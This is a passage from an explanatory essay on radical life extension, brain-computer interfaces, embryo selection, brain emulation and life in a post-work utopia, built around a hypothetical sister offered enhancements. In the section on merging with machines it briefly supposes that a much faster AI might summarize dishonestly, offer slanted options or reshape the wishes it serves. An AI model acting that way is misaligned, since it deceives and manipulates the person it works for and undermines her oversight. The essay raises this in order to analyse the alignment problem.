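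The view that a life can be full would overturn the result. On this view, it is bad to die before about 70 but not much better to live past it, so the young would be risking the years that matter to gain years that add little. Bostrom thinks the view confuses age with the illness and loneliness that now come with it. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. That is decent evidence that old people value their lives, but we can't infer much from it about whether anyone would value living past the age of 800.

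Häggström's strongest complaint is that Bostrom doesn't mention consent at all. Häggström accepts that requiring everyone on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but thinks that a solid majority of the world's population should agree first. A surgeon may not operate on a patient who refuses, however good the odds. Bostrom does write that his analysis implies no particular policy. The objections still leave a narrower point, that a long delay means more deaths and anyone who argues for one should count them.

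### How much faster medicine could go

Whether the sister benefits depends on when the treatment arrives. At her level of risk, she has a 79% chance of living another ten years, a 45% chance of living twenty and a 12% chance of living thirty. Even a partial treatment would be enough if it kept her alive until a better one came.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a well-known case for speed in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He borrowed the economists' idea of marginal returns. A farm with plenty of workers and no land gains little from another worker, and in the same way a laboratory may gain little from more intelligence if it is short of something else. He listed what it might be short of:

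- time, because cells and animals grow at their own speed;
- data that nobody has yet collected;
- predictability, since some systems are too chaotic for any mind to forecast;
- permission, because laws, trials and habits slow things down;
- physical possibility.

Amodei thought these would limit powerful AI at first, but that over time it would find ways around most of them, for example by inventing better measurements or replacing animal experiments with experiments in a dish. He guessed that it could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into five to ten. He included a doubling of the human lifespan to about 150 in that progress, and noted that life expectancy had already almost doubled in the twentieth century.

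The comparison with the earlier rise in life expectancy is weaker than it looks, as Amodei partly acknowledged. Much of that rise came from saving children, who had most of their lives ahead of them, and countries where almost every child survives cannot repeat it. Raising life expectancy from 75 to 150 by cutting death rates by the same proportion at every age would mean preventing about 99.8% of the deaths that now occur at each age. Nobody will get near 150 unless medicine slows ageing.

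Demographers have reached much the same conclusion from the records. In *Implausibility of Radical Life Extension in Humans in the Twenty-First Century* (2024), S. Jay Olshansky and colleagues found that gains in life expectancy slowed overall from 1990 to 2019 in Hong Kong, the United States and the countries with the longest-lived populations. They estimated that no more than about 15% of women and 5% of men are likely to reach 100, and judged radical life extension implausible this century unless medicine can markedly slow biological ageing. Amodei's prediction depends on that exception, so the study doesn't refute it. But no such slowing had appeared in the figures by 2019, so the case for expecting it has to rest on laboratory evidence.

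The clearest test so far of AI in drug development is rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, an age-related disease that gradually scars the lungs. According to Insilico Medicine's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026), one of the company's AI systems identified the protein to target, and another generated the molecule that blocks it. Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III* reports the results of an earlier trial with 71 patients in China. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98.4 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on placebo could breathe out 20.3 millilitres less. These results are promising because existing drugs can only slow the disease, but the trial was short and its 71 patients were divided among several groups.

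The next trial, which is meant to settle the matter, will follow 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres for 52 weeks, and neither they nor their doctors will know who is getting the drug. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first dose on 9 September. The trial's lead investigator, Zuojun Xu, expects approval to take three to four years from the start of this phase, even under favourable conditions. Greater intelligence at the design stage would not shorten a 52-week trial. Approval would also cover only one uncommon disease, so it would hardly change average life expectancy.

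Amodei argued that trials are slow largely because most drugs work only slightly, and that regulators approved the Covid vaccines in months because the vaccines plainly worked. The arithmetic supports him. If a drug halved the death rate of people like the sister, a one-year trial with about 6,000 volunteers would have a good chance of showing it, but the trial would need nearly 200,000 if the drug cut deaths by only a tenth. A short trial could therefore show that a treatment that reversed ageing saves lives, but it could not rule out harm that takes ten years to appear.

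Researchers would like to save time by measuring ageing directly, with "clocks" that estimate the body's biological age from chemical signs. Insilico Medicine reports that patients on rentosertib looked younger on six such clocks. No one has proven that a younger reading means a longer life, and a sick person's reading may fall only because they have become less sick.

A more direct attempt to make old cells young began in 2026, and it doesn't depend on AI. The Japanese scientist Shinya Yamanaka had found that four genes can return an adult cell to an embryo-like state, from which it can become any kind of cell. This discovery earned a Nobel Prize in 2012 (Park, 2026, *Eye Cells May Have Been Rejuvenated for the First Time in People*). Full reprogramming would be disastrous inside a living person, because an eye cell would stop being an eye cell. Partial reprogramming uses three of the four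 genes for a limited time, in the hope of making a cell young again without changing its type.

In the trial, as *World-first* (Ledford, 2026) describes it, a virus carries the three genes into the nerve cells that connect the eye to the brain. Glaucoma damages these cells, which don't normally regrow in adults. The genes switch on while the patient takes an antibiotic and switch off when the patient stops. In 2020, researchers used the same three genes to reverse vision loss in old mice and in mice with glaucoma. Up to 12 people with glaucoma are due to receive the treatment, and some people with another optic nerve disease may receive it later.

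In October, Life Biosciences (2026), which is running the trial, reported on the first three patients after 56 days. None had a serious adverse event, and the independent safety board recommended tripling the dose. Two of the three did better on a standard visual field test, with a clear improvement at 28% or more of the points tested. This is weak evidence that the treatment improves vision, because the trial has no comparison group, patients know they were treated, and people often do better on eye tests with practice.

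Safety is the larger worry. Reprogramming might push some cells towards cancer, and Matt Kaeberlein, who co-founded a longevity company, told Ledford that the potential for catastrophic side effects is high. He considers the eye a sensible place to begin because a failure there is less likely to kill. Life Biosciences says it is not trying to rejuvenate the whole body at this point. By late 2026, researchers have preliminary signs of benefit in two people's eyes and no evidence that any treatment stops a human from ageing. Decades of accelerated research might well be enough for a person of 30, but the sister's prospects depend heavily on the first ten or fifteen years.

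### Nature or condition

Suppose the treatment works and the sister takes it every few years. Even if ageing is no longer a typical human trait, her body still tends to age, just as a short-sighted man is still short-sighted while he wears his glasses. If clinics instead edited embryos so that the resulting adults never aged and their children inherited the change, they would not have the tendency at all.

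Her mind is mostly the same as before. She learns as fast as she did when she was young, but she still forgets as people do, and by the age of 600 she may remember little of her first century. The section on life without work covers whether so long a life would bore her. She can love, envy and grieve by the same mechanisms as her brother, so on Samuels's account her nature has hardly changed.

Her condition has changed far more. She is still mortal, but she can no longer predict roughly when she will die, and a careless step off a kerb could deprive her of a thousand years of life instead of twenty. The change would be greater still if everyone took the treatment. At a death rate of 0.07% a year, a world of eight billion people would have fewer than six million deaths annually, compared with some 62 million at Bostrom's daily figure. To keep its population steady, it could have only one birth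 a year for every 1,400 people, compared with about one for every 60 today. Most adults would go centuries at a time without a young child in the family.

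## Thinking speed and capacity: implants, genes and brain emulation

The sister's second offer is a faster mind. After rejuvenation, she thinks as fast as a healthy 30-year-old, which is quick enough among other people but very slow compared with a computer.

| | Human brain | Electronic hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Pace | A few pulses a second in an average cortical neuron, a few hundred in a busy one | Billions of clock cycles a second |
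| Signal speed | Up to about 120 metres a second in the fastest nerves, often under 10 in the brain | About 200 million metres a second in optical fibre |
| Size | About 1.3 litres, inside a skull | A building, or many buildings |
| Power | About 20 watts | About 700 watts for one AI chip of the 2022 generation |

A nerve signal travelling at 10 metres a second takes a hundredth of a second to cross 10 centimetres of brain. Light in an optical fibre covers 2,000 kilometres in that time, so a machine with parts in Lisbon and Berlin could coordinate them about as fast as a brain coordinates its two sides.

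The table overstates the machine's advantage in one respect, because a neuron may combine thousands of inputs before it fires, while a clock cycle completes only a small step, and the brain's 86 billion neurons all work at once. *Is artificial consciousness achievable?* (2024) puts standard computers up to eight orders of magnitude ahead of the brain in processing speed, but says the brain is more energy-efficient and needs fewer examples to learn something.

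Estimates of the brain's total computation are rough. *Artificial Stupidity* cites an upper figure from Bostrom of about 10¹⁷ operations a second. In a 2020 report, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith thought 10¹⁵ was more likely than not to be enough to match what the brain does. One Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, performs roughly 10¹⁵. By Carlsmith's figure, a single chip has the raw computing power of a brain but uses 35 times the electricity. By Bostrom's, it takes 100 chips and 70 kilowatts, which costs about seven dollars an hour at ten cents a kilowatt-hour. The brain is far more efficient, but people can expand a machine by buying more chips, while the sister can't expand her brain by buying more neurons.

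Growing her a larger brain would help less than one might expect, because longer connections mean longer delays and more energy. Communication between neurons already takes 35 times as much energy as computation in the human cortex, as Xie and Alanwar report in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026). Evolution has run something like the experiment. Mammalian brains grew several thousandfold in volume while their electrical rhythms kept much the same frequencies, according to Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*

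### Ten bits a second

Individual neurons are slow, but the speed of a whole person's thinking matters more here. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates it at about 10 bits a second. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The estimate is based on how many different things a person could do in a given time, counting only differences that matter to the task.

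Take a fast typist who copies 120 words a minute. That is 2 words, or about 10 characters, every second. A keyboard has dozens of keys, so each character might seem to carry 5 or 6 bits, but English is so predictable that a reader who has seen the text so far can usually guess what comes next. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, estimated that a character of English carries only about 1 bit. So

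2 words/s × 5 characters/word × 1 bit/character = 10 bits/s.

How hard the typist hits a key doesn't count, because it doesn't change the text. The typist relies on the text being predictable, since typing slows sharply when the letters are random.

A typist's fingers may be the limit, so Zheng and Meister looked at tasks where people take in information first and move afterwards. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor inspects a Rubik's cube and then solves it without looking. The cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements, which is 65 bits, and one record-holder needed 5.5 seconds of inspection, or 12 bits a second. A memory champion learned the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds, or 18 bits a second. The rates for other tasks were 5 bits a second for memorising binary digits, 7 for Tetris and 10 for the computer game StarCraft.

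The figure is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. Zheng and Meister's own table also lists speech at 39 bits a second, reading at 28 to 45 and object recognition at 30 to 50. Estimates vary partly because some methods account for more context than others. *From "um" to "yeah"* (2024) used a language model to measure how surprising each word of a conversation was, given the words before it, and got 13 bits a second for English, where the earlier method gave 39. *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task* puts the capacity of the part of the mind that resolves competing signals at only 3 to 4 bits a second.

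The other half of the claim is that the senses gather about a billion bits a second. Each cone, a colour-detecting cell in the eye, can transmit about 270 bits a second, so 6 million cones can transmit 1.6 billion. But the retina compresses this before it reaches the brain. Zheng and Meister put the capacity of the optic nerve at 100 million bits a second or less, and Xie and Alanwar cite an estimate, scaled up from guinea pigs, that the actual flow is nearer 10 million. The famous ratio of a hundred million to one therefore compares the output of the cones with behaviour. If we use the optic nerve instead, the ratio is between one million and ten million to one, which is still enormous and unexplained.

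The main objection to the 10-bit limit comes from the neuroscientists Britton Sauerbrei and Andrew Pruszynski. According to Xie and Alanwar, the two argue that the limit appears to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement, which they say occupies most of the neurons in the nervous system. Sauerbrei does accept the findings on conscious tasks, and Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025) quotes him calling them "airtight".

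Paradromics, which makes brain implants, tries to estimate the missing part from a person's posture. If 14 groups of joints can each take 10 positions and are sampled 10 times a second, describing the posture takes 14 × log₂10 × 10, or about 465 bits a second. Like counting the keys on the keyboard, this gives too high a figure, because a knee that is bent now will almost certainly be bent a tenth of a second later, and the exact angle of an elbow rarely matters to what someone is doing. A gymnast may well exceed 10 bits a second, but counting joints can't show by how much.

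Another objection, from Jiang, is that all these measurements come from people acting through ordinary bodies, so they can't rule out a faster stream of plans inside the head. The cubing result is evidence against such a stream, though not conclusive, because people take in the cube about as slowly as they turn it. The objection about movement matters least when comparing the sister with a machine, because she wants to do mathematics and plan her affairs, which both take deliberate thought.

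At 10 bits a second, a person takes in little information over a lifetime. Eighty years is about 2.5 billion seconds, so someone who never slept would take in 25 billion bits, or about 3 gigabytes. With eight hours' sleep a night, the total is about 2 gigabytes. A home internet connection of 100 megabits a second could transmit the larger amount in about four minutes. Neither figure is the size of a mind, because both leave out what a person inherits and count only what she could not have predicted from what she already knew. Zheng and Meister put the brain's storage capacity at no more than 50 terabytes, some ten thousand times what a lifetime supplies, so a person's learning is limited by the rate of intake long before storage runs out.

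### Implants

A brain-computer interface reads signals from the brain or writes signals to it. In the most successful kind, a surgeon places electrodes in the brain areas that control movement. The patient tries to move a hand or say a word, software learns which pattern of neural spikes goes with which attempt, and a language model corrects the output. *Superintelligence Superintimate* (2026) describes how interfaces for people who cannot speak have progressed from spelling letter by letter to producing conversational text and natural-sounding speech.

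An implant that decoded imagined handwriting reached 90 characters a minute in 2021, which is 1.5 bits a second at one bit per character. In 2023, two teams reported speech implants that reached 62 and 78 words a minute, or about 5 and 6.5 bits a second at five characters per word.

Neuralink, the company Elon Musk co-founded, had 21 participants in January 2026. According to company figures relayed in Tesla Mag's *Neuralink*, some typed at up to 40 words a minute by imagining that each of ten fingers stood for a letter. Several participants reached 8 to 10 bits a second, the average range for able-bodied people using a mouse, and one passed 10 in his first week. In November the US Food and Drug Administration allowed the company to begin a pivotal trial, which can support an application to sell a device. By then it had more than 30 participants, as Silverman reports in *Elon Musk's Neuralink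 Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain*. The implant is still experimental. These results are very good for people who can't move, bringing them roughly level with able-bodied people.

The companies have in mind making people cleverer than others, though nobody in these trials is trying to become so. Neuralink plans to start implanting healthy people by 2030, according to UNIAN's *Творець ChatGPT зайнявся розробкою технології об'єднання мозку людини з ШІ*. Merge Labs, which Sam Altman co-founded, appeared in January 2026 with $252 million from investors including OpenAI. It wants to reach neurons with molecules and ultrasound instead of implants in brain tissue, and it says it is thinking "in decades rather than years" (Observer's *Sam Altman's Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk's Neuralink* (2026)).

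Better hardware is plausible. *Ultrasound imaging of the brain* (Aleph, 2026) estimates that a thousand electrodes capture at most 0.001% of the brain. Aleph has imaged the blood vessels of a living brain through an intact skull, but such images don't record thought, and blood flow responds to neurons over seconds. Adding more wires displaces more tissue. In November Neuralink received a patent on an alternative, though a patent doesn't show that the method works in a person. *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (Inside BCI, 2026) describes a design in which neurons grown outside the body lie on the surface of the cortex and send their own fibres into it. A camera or electrodes read the neurons, and light writes to them.

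Suppose it does, and the sister has a million channels. Zheng and Meister predict that she would still communicate at about 10 bits a second, and that a telephone would serve her just as well. They call the belief that she would communicate faster "the Musk illusion". Her thoughts come one at a time, but because she could think any of a thousand things in the next second, she feels as if she already has them all in mind and can't get them out fast enough.

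Electrodes record neural signals and software extracts states from them, but Jiang explains that a person means to express only some of those states. Extra channels can give a sharper recording of the language areas, which picks up the word she is about to say, along with the word she is silently reading and the three she considered and rejected. If the message is to be hers, she has to choose among them. Prediction can save her some steps, as it does on a phone keyboard, so Jiang expects real gains from better interfaces, but with sharply diminishing returns.

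Writing to the brain poses a similar difficulty. A pianist's skill depends on the length of her fingers, the strength of her hands and thousands of hours of correcting errors by ear. Copying the activity of her cortex into someone else's would produce commands for hands that person doesn't have. Stimulation might speed up practice without replacing it. Jiang leaves aside purely factual knowledge. That might be easier to write, but each brain stores facts in its own arrangement of connections, and no one knows how to add a new fact.

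The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that neural engineering may never be able to get past the brain's speed limit. This is uncertain because nobody knows what causes the limit. Markus Meister said in the same article that the gap between the senses and behaviour would be smaller if people could think a thousand thoughts at once, and that almost nothing is known about why they can't. A treatment that allowed even two thoughts at once would help the sister more than any number of electrodes, but it would have to change how her brain works, which a cable can't do.

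### Genes

Much of the influence genes have on intelligence seems to come while the brain is growing, so the sister, at 70, is too old to benefit from changing hers. Parents could choose for their children, most simply through embryo selection. A fertility clinic creates several embryos, reads their DNA, and gives each a polygenic score, a prediction that adds up the small effects of thousands of genetic variants. The parents then choose the embryo with the highest score to implant.

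In *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom calculated how many IQ points embryo selection could add. They assumed that genes with simple additive effects explain half the variance in IQ, which has a standard deviation of 15 points, and that half of this genetic variance occurs between siblings. The standard deviation among one couple's embryos is then 15 × √(½ × ½), or 7.5 points. The best of ten random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so choosing the best of ten embryos would add an average of 11.5 points. Choosing the best of two would add 4.2, the best of a hundred 18.8, and the best of a thousand 24.3.

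Those figures hold only if the score captures the additive effects perfectly. In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019), Ehud Karavani and colleagues found that the scores available at the time would give an average gain of about 2.5 points over a randomly chosen embryo. They also tested the method on large families with adult children, and in most of them the child with the highest score for height was not the tallest.

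Both results fit the formula expected gain = 15 × *r* × √½ × *m*, where *r* is the correlation between score and IQ, and *m* is how many standard deviations the best embryo lies above the mean.

| Correlation of score with IQ | Best of 5 | Best of 10 | Best of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2.5 points | 3.3 | 5.3 |
| 0.4 | 4.9 | 6.5 | 10.6 |
| 0.71 (Shulman and Bostrom's ideal) | 8.7 | 11.5 | 18.8 |

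In 2024 the Guardian reported that an American start-up, Heliospect Genomics, was telling customers to expect a gain of more than six points from choosing among ten embryos. The table shows that this would require a correlation of about 0.4. Scores have improved since 2019, so the claim isn't absurd, but the company was selling the service, and no child selected this way has grown up and taken a test. Scores also tend to predict less well between siblings than between strangers, because they partly reflect the homes that parents provide.

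Larger gains would require repeated selection. Shulman and Bostrom describe growing eggs and sperm from the stem cells of the best embryos, crossing them, and selecting again, which would fit many generations into a few years. They estimate that ten rounds of selecting the best of ten embryos could add as many as 130 IQ points. Scientists have bred mice from eggs made from stem cells, so the idea has some basis. The estimate is harder to believe, because nobody has seen a genome like the one this process would produce, and an IQ of 230 has no clear meaning on a scale that only ranks people against each other.

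Editing embryos' genes directly would remove the need for breeding. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls, altering a single gene to try to prevent HIV infection, and he went to prison for it. Intelligence involves thousands of variants, each with an effect of a fraction of an IQ point, and many of the variants in polygenic scores are merely located near the ones that affect intelligence. If each correct edit added a fifth of a point, a gain of 20 points would take a hundred correct edits with no damage elsewhere in the genome.

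Small average gains could matter a great deal to a society. If every child gained 11.5 points, the share with an IQ above 145 on today's scale would rise from about 1 in 740 to 1 in 80, and research might speed up accordingly. But parents who choose an embryo in December 2026 will not have a 20-year-old until 2047, and computing can change a great deal in twenty years. In 2007, Microsoft researchers proposed keeping automated programs off websites by asking visitors to tell photographs of cats from those of dogs, because software was so bad at it. The adult of 2047 would still have nerves that conduct at the usual speed, and she would be brilliant in the way that some people already are.

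### Brain emulation

The third option, whole brain emulation, avoids the limits of living tissue by replacing it with a digital mind. It requires scanning a brain finely enough to see the connections between neurons, reconstructing the wiring from the images, and running a model in which each simulated neuron behaves like the original.

At present, the scan destroys the brain. Technicians preserve the tissue with chemicals, cut it into slices at least a few hundred times thinner than a sheet of paper, and photograph them with electron microscopes. Software then traces each fibre from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which.

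The largest complete wiring map of an adult animal's brain published by the end of 2024 was a fruit fly's. It has about 139,000 neurons and more than 50 million connections, and proofreading it took roughly 33 person-years. In 2025 the MICrONS consortium published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, about a five-hundredth of the animal's brain, with about 84,000 neurons and half a billion connections. The team had first recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons while the mouse watched videos, so they could compare the cells' activity with their wiring.

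A human brain has over 600,000 times as many neurons as the fly's, so proofreading at the same rate would take 20 million person-years. The mouse images came to about 1.6 petabytes, and a human brain has more than a million times the volume, so its images would take up some 2 billion terabytes. Better software will cut the labour, and a superintelligence could take over this sort of work, so these numbers are a reason to expect human emulation after superintelligence rather than before it.

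Emulating a brain also takes much more than a map of its wiring. Biologists published the wiring of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, in 1986, but no emulation yet reproduces all the worm's behaviour. Electron microscope images don't directly show how strong a connection is, how hormones and other chemicals alter it, or how it changes when the animal learns.

A 2024 model of the fly brain by Philip Shiu and colleagues shows how much wiring alone can predict. The model included almost no other biology, and every neuron followed the same very simple rule. When the researchers activated the simulated neurons that taste sugar, the activity spread to the neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts, and experiments on real flies confirmed many of the model's predictions. But this response is close to a reflex, which depends mostly on which neurons connect to which. Whether the sister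 would still remember her brother depends on details that the model leaves out.

The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, by Niccolò Zanichelli and colleagues, reviews progress in recording what neurons do, mapping their connections, and building the model. Recording lags badly in mammals. Nobody can record every neuron in a mouse's or a person's brain at once, and without such recordings researchers have little to test an emulation against.

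Computing power may be a smaller obstacle, depending on how much detail an emulation needs. In their 2008 roadmap, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom estimated that running a brain emulation would take 10¹⁸ operations a second for a model of spiking neurons, 10²² for one with detailed electrical behaviour, and 10²⁵ for one that includes the cells' chemistry. The fastest supercomputers already exceed the first figure, but the last is ten million times larger. No one knows which level of detail is needed to emulate a person.

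If emulation worked, it would raise the limit on thinking speed itself. With enough hardware, the digital sister could think a thousand times faster, living through a year of thought in under nine hours and handling 10,000 bits a second. She could also copy herself and have the copies work on different problems. But she would need changes to her design to have a new kind of mind, because speed alone would not give her one, any more than it would Vinge's dog. The section on survival covers whether she would be the same woman even before such changes.

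### Keeping pace by merging

None of the ways of speeding up thought that keep a living brain comes near the speed of a machine. Erler and Müller (2025), in *The use and abuse of artificial intelligence (AI) for human enhancement*, summarise Musk's view that progress in AI threatens to make humans obsolete unless they merge with it. They add that the details of how this would happen are much less clear.

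A rule from computing helps to fill them in. Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that speeding up part of a job helps only as much as the rest of the job allows. Let the sister's brain do a fraction *f* of the steps in her thinking, and let the added machinery do the others *k* times faster. If each step has to wait for the one before, the whole runs faster by a factor of

1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*k*).

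Suppose the machinery is a million times faster than her brain. If her brain does half the steps, she thinks twice as fast as before. If it does a hundredth, she thinks about 100 times as fast, and the machine sits idle over 99% of the time. To reach even half the machine's own speed, her brain must do no more than about one step in a million. A rival machine with no brain attached has no such delay, so a merged sister can keep pace with it only if her brain does almost none of the steps.

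It is then doubtful that *she* has become faster. Erler and Müller discuss a common distinction between enhancements and tools. A calculator, for example, does a long multiplication for its owner but doesn't improve her own ability. They also consider the extended mind thesis, which holds that a device can be part of someone's mind if she relies on it closely enough. If that is right, the enlarged mind keeps pace, but a brain that does a millionth of the steps is a very small part of that mind.

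The best reply is that the brain could still set the goals, which needs very little bandwidth. A choice among 1,000 options is about 10 bits, so she could make one every second. In Jiang's account, ordinary action already works in a similar way. Someone solving a Rubik's cube decides which face to turn a few times a second, and the spinal cord, muscles and practised habits handle the rest. Conscious choice has always been slow and relied on faster processes to carry it out, and on this view the machine would take over that role from her body.

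Unlike her hands, however, the machine would draw up the options she chooses from, and she couldn't check its results as easily as she can see that a cube is solved. At a million times her speed, it would do eleven and a half days of thinking for each second of hers. A 100,000-word report would take her about seven hours to read at an average pace, and in that time the machine would do the equivalent of some 800 years of thinking. She would have to rely on its summaries. Her choices would settle what happens only if the machine summarized honestly and offered fair options. Ensuring that it does is the alignment problem again, and an implant doesn't solve it. If the device can write to her brain as well as read from it, the machine might even shape the wishes it is supposed to serve.

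Jiang notes that a sensitive recording through an interface may detect a preference or an emotion before the person is willing to state it, so a machine might learn what the sister wants more accurately than she could tell it. That would be useful if the machine were built to help her. But a preference she hasn't endorsed is only evidence of what she might decide, and if she has to confirm it, she can still communicate only a few bits a second.

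Her brother can manage those without surgery. If they both own equally capable machines that do as they are asked, he can state his goals aloud about as fast as her implant sends hers, and he knows as much as she does about whether the machine is obeying. The digital sister is better placed than either of them because, at a thousand times human speed, she could read the 100,000 words in 25 seconds and ask the machine to show its reasoning. But a machine a million times faster than a person would still be a thousand times faster than her.

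## The human condition when nothing needs human effort

The treatments offered so far would change the sister's body and mind. A superintelligence that could provide them could also grow her food, do her job and teach her grandchildren. It could do the same for her brother, who has refused every treatment, so his circumstances would change even though his nature stayed the same.

### Arendt's conditions

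Arendt's *The Human Condition* (1958) gives the best-known list of those circumstances: life itself, birth and death, worldliness (living among things that people have made), plurality (the fact that many different people share the world) and the Earth. She matched life to labour, worldliness to work and plurality to action. Labour, such as growing and cooking food, meets the needs of life. Work makes lasting things, such as tables and houses. Action takes place directly between people, above all in politics, when somebody starts something whose outcome nobody can control.

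Superintelligence would end most labour, but not the needs that people work to meet. A biological human would still get hungry every few hours, but would never have to work for food. A person emulated on a computer would need electricity instead of food.

Death would become rarer among people who accept rejuvenation, who might live 1,400 years on average by Bostrom's estimate. The effect on birth might have troubled Arendt more. She thought birth, more than death, might be the central idea of political thought, because each newcomer arrives as a stranger and can begin something new. If the population of rejuvenated people stayed the same size, it would have very few newcomers. A rejuvenated woman of 300 could also make a fresh start, but she would bring three centuries of habits and loyalties with her.

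The change to the made world would be less obvious. For Arendt, houses and tables give people a stable place to live because they are meant to outlast their owners. If the sister lives for a thousand years, she will outlast her house, and if machines can rebuild it overnight whenever she likes, it may last less than a week.

Plurality would survive best, since people would still differ and disagree. Copying emulations could weaken it, because Arendt thought action would be pointless among endless copies of the same person. A thousand new copies of the digital sister would have little to discuss until their experiences made them different. It is more likely that people would still disagree but have nothing left to decide together, because machines would govern for them.

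Arendt called emigration to another planet the most radical change in the human condition she could imagine, because the emigrants would have to live under conditions people had made. She thought they would still be human. An emulation in a virtual city would undergo most of the same change while still on Earth, because its surroundings would also be artificial.

People would still have a human condition if nothing needed their effort. Arendt held that whatever people come into lasting contact with becomes a condition of their lives, including the things they make. A machine that met every need would become such a condition, and people would depend on it as their ancestors depended on the weather.

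Arendt expected automated factories to free people from labour within a few decades. She feared the result, because modern society had come to value labour above all else and had forgotten the higher activities that made freedom from it worth having. She could think of nothing worse than "a society of laborers without labor". Her forecast was wrong. In Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024), a podcast interview, Bostrom estimates that people work perhaps 25% less than they did almost a century ago, when John Maynard Keynes predicted that they would soon scarcely need to work at all. They took most of the productivity gains as extra consumption rather than more leisure. But they had that choice only because employers still wanted their labour, so the failure of Arendt's forecast doesn't show what people would do if no employer wanted it.

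### From abundance to plasticity

Bostrom (2024), in *Deep Utopia*, supposes that people develop superintelligence safely and use it well, and asks what would then give life a point. He distinguishes several kinds of utopia, which become steadily more radical:

- A utopia of government and culture has fairer laws and kinder customs, but people may still go short of things.
- A post-scarcity utopia has plenty of everything people need.
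- In a post-work utopia, machines do nearly all the jobs.
- In a post-instrumental utopia, no practical purpose requires human effort, paid or unpaid.
- In a plastic utopia, people can also reshape their bodies, minds and surroundings at will.

The step from the third to the fourth matters most. In a review of Bostrom's *Deep Utopia*, Hammerton (2024) explains that Bostrom calls the loss of jobs "shallow redundancy". People in this position have lost their wages, which a later section covers, but they still have reasons to make an effort. They need to exercise to keep their hearts strong, study Italian if they want to speak it, and bring up their children. Bostrom's remedy is a culture that teaches people to enjoy conversation, nature, games and the arts. Hammerton finds this persuasive, partly because Bostrom gives historical examples.

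"Deep redundancy" takes away the man's remaining reasons to make an effort. Tiny robots exercise his muscles while he sleeps, and a machine edits his brain so that he can speak Italian by morning. A robot is better than he is at changing nappies, teaching his children and comforting them. He can still do all these things himself, but he could get a better result by asking. In the podcast interview, Bostrom says the things people have to do are like an insect's exoskeleton, which holds its soft parts in shape, and asks what would happen to the human soul without them.

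Some of his examples are stronger than others. Exercise is the simplest, because someone who jogs only for his heart has no reason to jog once his heart stays healthy without it. Learning would stay useful for longer, because installing a skill means rewriting connections in the brain, perhaps trillions of them. In *Transcript for Interview with Nick Bostrom* (Bi, 2025), Bostrom says this would take a mature superintelligence.

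Understanding might be useful even when nothing needs human effort. *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?* (2026) argues that people who delegate their work still need to be able to set goals, give reasons, challenge results, refuse or revise them, and take part in decisions. A citizen, for example, can't challenge a budget she doesn't understand. This is a reason to have knowledge, but not to study for it if a machine can install it.

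Parenting is the weakest example. Bi bets that most parents would not want to hand over their role completely, even to a robot that was better at every part of it. Bostrom agrees that continuing a particular relationship has value in itself, which might be lost even if nobody could detect the substitution.

Plasticity also gives people what Bostrom calls autopotency. *New Book Summary*, a reader's digest of his book, defines this as the ability to modify ourselves and our own internal states. People with this power need never feel bored, because they can switch boredom off. In Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, the psychiatrist Scott Alexander points out that this limits how bad utopia can feel, since permanent bliss is always available. He worries that people might feel their lives are full of meaning when they aren't.

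### Five answers on one Tuesday

Bostrom's answer is what The Independent reports he calls "five rings of defence": pleasure, the texture of experience, activity done for its own sake, artificial purpose, and ties to culture and other people. An ordinary day is a good test of them. Suppose it is a Tuesday twenty years after the first offer, in a world where nothing needs human effort any more. The sister is 90 and has the body of a 30-year-old. Her brother, who has aged normally, turns 85 today.

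She wakes up happy because she has set her brain to be happy. Bostrom thinks that people dismiss pleasure too quickly and that it might be the most important part of the answer. Anyone who has woken up depressed will see his point. But she would be just as happy if she stayed in bed, so her happiness gives her no reason to do one thing rather than another.

Bostrom uses "texture" to mean the content of an experience, such as the beauty or truth that someone takes pleasure in. For example, a woman who has accepted sharper hearing walks in the woods before breakfast. She can pick out each bird in the dawn chorus, and she knows why it sings. She takes pleasure in something beyond the feeling itself, which answers the complaint that bliss would be empty, but she is still only a spectator.

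At ten she goes swimming. Her muscles don't need the exercise, but she likes to swim. A machine could carry her across the lake, but then she wouldn't have swum. Other activities would do as well, and in a blog post about the book, Smith mentions Bostrom's suggestions of building sandcastles, watching birds and witty conversation. She gets out of the lake when she has had enough of swimming, and nothing she does later depends on it.

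In the afternoon she practises a Schubert sonata. She could have the skill installed, but she has made it a rule to learn by practice, which makes this an artificial purpose. Golfers follow a similar rule when they try to get the ball into the hole only by hitting it with a club. The pianist's rule makes effort, failure and progress possible again. But she can drop it as soon as practice goes badly, and with autopotency she could even delete her wish to play well.

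In the evening she plays the sonata, with mistakes, at her brother's birthday party. He asked for it months ago. A machine would play it better, but he wanted to hear it from her. In Bostrom's general version of this case, if person A wants person B to have what B wants, and B wants A to do something herself, then A has a real purpose that she can't delegate. Bostrom admits that this bare version looks contrived but thinks subtler versions are common. Many traditions, for example, would not really continue if robots performed the rituals.

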